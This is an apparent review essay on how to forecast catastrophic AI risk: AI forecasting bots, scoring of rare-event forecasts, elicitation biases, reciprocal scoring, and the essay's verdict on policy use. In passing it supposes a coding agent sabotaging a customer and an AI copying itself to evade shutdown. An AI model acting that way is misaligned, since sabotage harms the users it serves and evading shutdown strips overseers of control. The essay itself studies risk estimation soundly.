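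The reanalysis does not overturn the July claim, since Cassi and the superforecasters still look about equal. It also shows how much most systems depend on a good crowd estimate. A company that wants to know whether its coding agent will sabotage a customer has no market price to start from. Where a price does exist, an AI system can still help improve the forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did worse than the consensus on heavily traded markets, but combining the two produced better forecasts than the consensus alone.

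Its earlier claim to match superforecasters rests on backtesting, which means asking a model about past events while trying to hide the answers from it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, warns that answers can leak through search results or training data. Contests about future events avoid this problem. By spring 2026, the bots in Metaculus's contest had cut their 20-point gap with the professionals to 1.25 points per question. Even in the near-tie that summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, as Wilson reports. In a separate public tournament that summer, AI agents held five of the top ten places on 20 August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes one of those agents.

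Averaging in more forecasters improves accuracy when they bring new information and reduces it when they mostly bring errors. In Wilson's results, the ten best bots together almost matched the professionals, but all 274 bots together lost to them by 12 points per question.

AI systems have two known weaknesses for tracking catastrophic risk. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. AI systems also underestimate AI progress, as people do. The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, which would address the objection about old human scores but not these two weaknesses.

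### What carries over to technology

| Method | Evidence from geopolitics | Evidence from technology |
|---|---|---|
| Short training | Randomised trials, 6% to 11% better scores | No comparable trial |
| Teams | Randomised trials, about 10% better than a simple average | The 2022 tournament used teams but had no group that worked alone throughout |
| Averaging or taking medians | Strong | About one standard deviation better than a typical participant in 2022 |
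| Weighting by record and making averages more extreme | Strong, after fitting to resolved questions | Little for human forecasters |
| Choosing people with good records | Strong, but not randomised | Equal to experts overall in 2022, worse on AI |
| Extending a trend | Hard for individuals to beat | Hard to beat in 2022, and accurate in older studies |

Taking the median of several people's forecasts is the only method with good evidence in both columns, and it takes almost no effort. It removes errors that differ between people, such as a misread question or a careless guess, but not errors that nearly everyone shares. In 2022, the median forecast was more accurate than most individuals' forecasts, but it was still much too low for AI's test scores.

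Training and teams probably improve technology forecasts too, since checking base rates and reading a colleague's criticism are not specific to elections. The size of the benefit is unknown. On the Great Barrier Reef questions, discussion improved the ranges people gave but hardly improved the groups' averages, and debate about AI risk has changed almost no one's views.

Selecting forecasters by track record is the hardest method to judge. Superforecasters made the most accurate predictions of how many novices would succeed in the 2025 laboratory trial, but their 2022 predictions about AI benchmarks were the least accurate of the main groups. Records on AI questions are a better basis for choosing a panel than general records, but few people have answered enough AI questions for the differences to mean much, so a mixed panel is safer for now.

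The Forecasting Research Institute could use its existing panel to partly settle whether structured methods make technology forecasts more accurate. It could give half of the roughly 400 experts and superforecasters an hour of training, put half in small discussion groups, and compare their scores on questions about AI that resolve within a year. Good Judgment's researchers ran a similar experiment more than a decade ago. The new experiment would still measure accuracy only on ordinary, short-term questions.

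## Scoring forecasts of events that have never happened

Two people can disagree by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe without either being proved wrong in their lifetime. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. If it is 0.1%, the chance is 99.0%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favor the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, so someone who thought the two estimates equally likely beforehand should then give the lower one a 52% chance of being right.

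| Years without a catastrophe | Chance if the risk is 1% a year | Chance if it is 0.1% a year | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 1.1 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 2.5 |
| 331 | 3.6% | 71.8% | 20 |

It would take 331 years without a catastrophe to reach a ratio of 20, which would make the undecided person about 95% sure of the lower estimate. A catastrophe in any single year would favour the 1% estimate by ten to one, which is as strong as the evidence for the lower estimate from about 254 years without one. These calculations also assume that the risk stays constant, but AI changes so quickly that the absence of a catastrophe in 2026 is weak evidence about the systems of 2030.

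### What a tenfold error costs

If the true risk is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% can expect a Brier score only 0.000081 worse than if she had said 0.1%, the same difference as between giving heads a 50.9% chance and a 50% chance on a fair coin. Her expected logarithmic score is about 0.0067 worse. If the true risk is 1% and she says 0.1%, her expected Brier score is worse by the same 0.000081, and her expected logarithmic score is worse by about 0.014.

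Scores favor the more accurate forecaster only on average over the long run. In any year without a catastrophe, whoever gave the lower forecast gets the better score, even if the higher forecast was closer to the true risk. If the true risk is 1% a year, a forecaster who says 0.1% has about a 90% chance of being ahead of one who says 1% after ten years.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%. They calculate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. These figures assume that the two answer different questions, so luck in the questions hides the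 difference between them. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, including about 1,000 on events rarer than 1%, but that is still far more than anyone could ask about catastrophes.

Systematic overestimates of rare events can be detected when such events keep happening, although Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect them. Someone who gives 1% to each of 1,000 unrelated events expects about ten of them to occur, and if only one does, she is almost certainly overestimating. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) studies a setting with enough data to check forecasts, because an AI model answers huge numbers of queries. It describes a way to predict, from a small test set, how often a model's users will send queries that are unusually likely to produce a harmful answer. The method extrapolates from the worst queries in the test. Its average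 error on a logarithmic scale was about 0.8, against 3.3 to 4.0 for a method that fitted a standard bell curve to the logarithms.

Forecasts of extremes can be poor even when data are plentiful. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, found that state-of-the-art weather models gave poorly calibrated forecasts of extreme wind speeds. Changing how they trained the models improved these forecasts but worsened calibration on ordinary winds. If the same trade-off applies to people, those with the best records on everyday questions may not be the best at judging extreme ones.

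Scoring also gives forecasters little reason to be honest about extinction, because nobody would be left to penalize a forecast that was too low. A forecaster who cares only about the score she will live to receive should put the risk at 0%, whatever she believes.

Scoring can also penalize forecasters whose warnings succeed. Suppose analysts tell the company with the coding agent that there is a 10% chance of a serious incident, and the company responds with safeguards that cut the risk to 1%. If no incident occurs, the analysts' Brier score is 0.01, a hundred times worse than that of a colleague who said 1%, although their warning may have prevented the incident. They could have forecast the risk "if the company changes nothing", but no one could have scored that forecast once the company acted.

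### Percentages, odds and very small numbers

People's stated probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the survey of 912 college graduates attached to the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 750,000 times lower when a follow-up asked for odds instead of percentages. The organisers showed people ten examples, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then had them complete the phrase "1 in X". For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

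The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so either could have caused the drop. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested separating them by showing some people the rare examples as percentages and others only common events as odds. An employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised staff, but thought it probably mattered less for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. If using odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their 0.38% chance of extinction from AI would become about 1 in 260,000.

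Format alone affects how risky a number seems. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "5%" less alarming than "5 out of every 100 people". They also find it hard to compare 1 in 500 with 1 in 700, and some think the second risk is larger because 700 is larger than 500. Probabilities below 1% are clearer as counts out of the same total, such as 1 in 10,000 and 10 in 10,000. Giving the same risk in two formats also helps.

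Experimenters have known since the 1940s that people tend to treat low probabilities as higher than they are, and found the pattern even among professors of mathematics and statistics. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, argues that the design of the question may cause part of this. In his model, a person's reported probability is a mixture of what she believes and a default that the question suggests:

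reported probability = (1 − α) × belief + α × default

Here α is the weight she puts on the default, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question and 25% for a question with four answers. In one experiment, Zihlmann asked people how likely they were to rank first in a group of four. Those who considered only whether they would come first said 38% on average, while those who had to divide their probability among all four ranks gave first place 22%. The defaults differed by 25 percentage points and the average answers by 16, so α was about 0.64. He found smaller shifts in the same direction among sports bettors and in a German central bank survey on inflation.

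A much smaller weight on the default could ruin an estimate of catastrophic risk. If a forecaster believes the risk is 0.1% but puts a weight of 2% on a default of 50%, she will report 1.1%. Zihlmann proposes asking different people the same question with different defaults, estimating the weight, α, from the gap between their answers, and solving the equation for the belief. The corrected figures predicted real outcomes better than the original answers did, but his four datasets concern much more likely events. When probabilities are tiny, the correction is very sensitive to errors in α. For a report of 1.1%, an α of 2% implies a belief of about 0.1%, an α of 1.5% implies 0.35%, and an α of 2.3% implies a belief below zero.

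Researchers don't yet have an established way to get reliable forecasts of low-probability events. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". A year later, the institute listed better methods for such forecasts as part of its upcoming work.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

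When organisers can't score a forecast against the outcome, they can score it against other people's forecasts. Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock argue for this in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), because ordinary tournaments depend on quick feedback and there is almost none for existential risk. They favour a method called reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain and test in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021).

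The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two groups that work separately and can't see each other's forecasts. Each participant predicts the other group's median forecast, and those who come closest win the largest prizes. A participant knows that the other group's members are skilled and will research the question, so her best guess about their answer should be her best guess about the truth.

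Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can lead them to agree on a poorly researched answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, do a quick search and say 100 million, or do nothing and say zero. Each of these agreements is stable, because anyone who gives a different number loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, and expect hard work to lead everyone to the same answer, only 500 million remains stable.

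To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions in early June 2021 about conditions on 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for being closest to the actual outcomes, another for being closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and the third by lottery. The table shows each group's median error on the researchers' standardised scale, where lower is better.

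| How participants could win | Error of best guesses | Error of full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Both groups with an incentive to be accurate beat the lottery group. Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on best guesses but slightly worse on full ranges (p = 0.03). The two groups spent similar amounts of time on the survey.

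The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but weak evidence that it gives accurate forecasts of catastrophes. The superforecasters in the experiment were competing to predict what would happen, on questions that skilled people usually answer nearly correctly. In forecasts of human extinction, both groups are predicting the answers of people whose own forecasts will never be checked against an outcome.

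Karger and colleagues' mathematical model of reciprocal scoring assumes that each forecaster receives a noisy but unbiased signal about the truth, so the noise averages out as more people take part. But if the true risk is 0.1% and both groups say 1% because they have absorbed the same mistaken argument, everyone who says 1% gets a perfect score and anyone who correctly says 0.1% is penalised. The same thing happens if the true risk is 10%. The method also cannot show which of two communities is right, because superforecasters could predict other superforecasters perfectly, and AI experts other AI experts, while the two communities remained far apart.

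It can also discourage people from using information that others lack. Someone who finds an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if she thinks the other group won't see it. Karger and colleagues reply that if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But one person finding it doesn't move the group's median. She would also have to persuade most of her colleagues, and debates about AI risk have rarely persuaded anyone. (The researchers also worry about laziness and about friends in different groups agreeing on their answers, and suggest anonymity and outside judges for people's written reasons.)

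Narayanan and Kapoor add that publishing results makes the problem worse. Anyone entering a new tournament can look up the 2022 medians and adjust them slightly, since the other group will probably do the same. The forecasts might then move closer together even if nobody has learned anything about AI.

Karger and colleagues have also used the method on questions with no observable answer. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how each of 13 American policies, such as a mask mandate, would change the number of deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can observe the same year with and without a policy, but researchers could compare the teams' rankings of the policies with later studies of similar policies. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe can't be checked even in this way.

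### Judging people on questions that resolve sooner

Another substitute is to trust forecasters who have done well on related questions whose answers are known sooner. *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes about 100 questions to distinguish skill from luck, which someone can answer within a year. It is much harder to establish whether the skill carries over to catastrophes.

*Long range subjective probability* (2016) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer horizons on the subjects where specialists had no advantage. So forecasting skill doesn't reliably carry over even between two slow-moving questions about international politics, and a forecaster's record on AI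 benchmarks may not show how well she judges the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity.

Early questions also test only part of the forecast. Suppose two people agree that there is a 30% chance that an AI will be able to copy itself and evade shutdown by 2030. One thinks this would lead to catastrophe 1% of the time and the other 30%, so their estimates for this route are 0.3% and 9%. They will get identical scores in 2030 because they disagree only about what happens afterwards. Conditional trees can help find early questions on which people disagree, but the last step to catastrophe always remains untested.

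In the 2022 tournament, weighting forecasters by their short-run accuracy would have left the estimates of long-run risk about where they were.

### Comparing AI with risks that have a record

Analysts can estimate the risk of some unprecedented disasters from data on smaller events. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer larger ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates like these because the physical system involved doesn't depend on human choices or inventions.

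An estimate of AI risk based on past cases depends on which cases the analyst chooses. People have compared AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and industrial accidents, but none of these cases involved a machine more capable than its makers. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from past deaths, as analysts do with terrorism. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction. It would also describe today's AI, while the worry is about future systems.

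Extrapolating from small disasters to large ones can go badly wrong, even with good data on the small ones. Suppose an analyst knows how often accidents kill 1,000 people and wants the rate for 800 million. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes accidents three times rarer, the larger disaster is about 650 times rarer than the smaller one, but if each increase makes them ten times rarer, it is 800,000 times rarer. A few decades of small accidents may not show which pattern holds, and both patterns may break down for disasters larger than any yet seen.

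### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster could justify an estimate with a record of similar events, a tested theory, or a personal history of accurate forecasts on comparable questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters of AI risk have none of these. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI ran from 0.25% to 12%. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligence, with no quantitative model behind it.

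They also argue that in a democracy, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A ban on the open release of AI models, for example, would place a heavy burden on some companies and researchers. "Experts say 3%" is a poor justification for that if the experts can't explain where the 3% came from. And if officials multiply even a 1% risk by billions of lives, almost any restriction will appear worthwhile, so a made-up number can decide the policy.

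Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers or take up forecasting, and then hear their worries repeated by colleagues. The logarithmic score also penalizes underestimates severely, so they think unsure forecasters will report the high end of their range. This last point is weaker than it sounds, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% should report the mean, 0.37%, which is well above the middle value but correct given her uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think those who want restrictions should bear the burden of proof.

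Critics of these forecasts disagree about policy, so distrust of the estimates can't settle what a government should do. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) responds to Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who dismiss tournament forecasts as a guide to extreme events and favour precaution against threats to whole systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust the estimates, but they oppose restricting AI development.

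Tetlock and colleagues concede that the tournaments that identified superforecasters deliberately used events organisers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. They also acknowledge that the benefits of training and selecting forecasters should shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly. Hypothetical curves in their paper help to show why the benefits shrink. To catch 84% of real threats, ordinary forecasters would raise false alarms about 67% of harmless cases, and superforecasters about 50%. That improvement is useful when half of the possible threats are real. If only one in 1,000 is real, about one alarm in 800 would be genuine with ordinary forecasters and one in 600 with superforecasters.

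Tetlock and colleagues argue that people who reject probabilities still use them without saying so. No government can afford to prepare for every imaginable disaster, and when it funds protection against one and ignores another, it is judging one more likely or more harmful. They say that if it refuses to compare likelihoods, anyone with a frightening enough story can block any technology. Stating the probabilities at least lets other people criticise them. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, makes a similar case in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, and adds that numerical forecasts let people track who is usually right about AI progress. But that record covers AI progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI milestones.

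The Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities around the world, defends asking experts for numbers by citing the Good Judgment Project's finding that numbers contain more information than words. But mass atrocities, unlike human extinction, have happened often enough for researchers to learn from past cases.

How much accuracy a government needs from a forecast depends on the decision. Imagine a safeguard that would halve the yearly risk of a disaster costing $1 trillion. If p is the current yearly risk, the safeguard saves p × 50% × $1 trillion a year on average. At $1 billion a year, it is worth buying if p is above 0.2%, so a forecaster who says 0.1% and one who says 1% would give opposite advice. At $10 million a year, the threshold falls to 0.002% and both would recommend it. Turning down the cheaper version would then make sense only if the government believes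 the risk is below 0.002%, doubts that the safeguard works, or objects to it for other reasons.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". The second condition rules out any safeguard whose only benefit is preventing an AI catastrophe, however small its drawbacks, so applying it amounts to treating the risk as zero. One reader of their essay objected that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high, and asked how the two could be confident that restrictions would increase a risk they considered so hard to estimate.

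Another reader pointed out that officials need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which they can't learn from an overall probability of doom. Sarma and colleagues agree that this makes a bare forecast of little use. They recommend that governments prepare for advanced AI as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments would write plans for several futures and decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. They would then not rely on a single number for the risk of catastrophe, but they would still have to decide how much to spend on each plan and whether to act at 20% automation or wait for 50%. Both choices depend on how likely they think disaster is.
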